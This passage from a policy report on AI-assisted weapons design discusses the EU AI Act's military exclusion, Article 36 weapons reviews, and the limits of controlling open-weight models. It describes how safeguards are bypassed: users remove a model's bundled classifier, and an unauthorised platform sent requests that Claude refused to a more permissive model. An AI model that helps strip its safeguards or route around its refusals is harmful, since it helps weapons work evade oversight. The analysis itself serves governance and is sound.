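| Chemical and biological weapons treaties | Development, possession and use | Member states, which must also ban private work |
| Laws of war on attacks | Use, including the protection of civilians | Everyone fighting in an armed conflict |

The EU AI Act adds little here. Under *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is public or private. One reason, according to the firm's copy of *Recital 24*, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

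Because of the word "exclusively", the act still covers the civilian use of a shipyard's design agent that works on both ferries and warships. However, the act places few requirements on many design tools even in civilian use, so coverage doesn't mean that anyone checks each drawing. The boundary of the exclusion can also be unclear. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

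Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the part of international law that bears most directly on weapons design. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty starts during development and applies whether people or agents design the weapon.

The Article 36 duty to review weapons has large gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, though its armed forces review weapons under their own policy. Article 36 places no direct duty on a freelance team like the one behind the Russian drone swarm. A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully, as when a soldier commits a war crime with a legal rifle.

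Faster design could strain these reviews. If agents produce a new version every month and a review takes three months, the lawyers will fall behind unless they decide which changes are big enough to count as a new weapon and review only those. They also need to know how the weapon behaves, so the records that let an engineer trace a number through a chain of agents would be just as useful to them.

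### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its controls because users run their own copies. The developer can't ban accounts or read sessions, and users can remove a classifier that comes with the model. It also can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

The same features make these models valuable for legitimate design work. A firm can keep its drawings on its own computers, which matters to shipyards and to agencies like the one behind ARCHER. Researchers can study the models' inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A firm with its own copy would have kept working in June 2026, when customers of Fable 5 lost access overnight.

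Anthropic accepts that open-weight models have many benefits but worries that they spread military expertise. It says their gap with the best closed models "should not be mistaken for safety", because the gap will eventually close. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Its drone tests still support part of it, because the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the closed Opus 5 by much less in some tests than in others. The gap therefore delays the spread of expertise for some tasks but hardly at all for others.

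Closed models' safeguards are still worth having, especially for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, but they are less effective when a good substitute exists. When Claude would refuse a request, the unauthorised platform for life scientists automatically sent it to a more permissive model from another company. For the same reason, stricter engineering safeguards on Claude could inconvenience thousands of drone designers and barely slow a weapons group that can already do the same work with Kimi K3.

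Anthropic calls for research into more robust safety methods for open-weight models. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. That may work for rare knowledge about particular weapons, but developers can't leave out structural mechanics or control theory without ruining the model for designing ferries and bridges. With open-weight models, control therefore has to rely more on manufacturers, suppliers of materials and components, and the state, because a group that designs a weapon on its own computer still needs motors, electronics and somewhere to test it.
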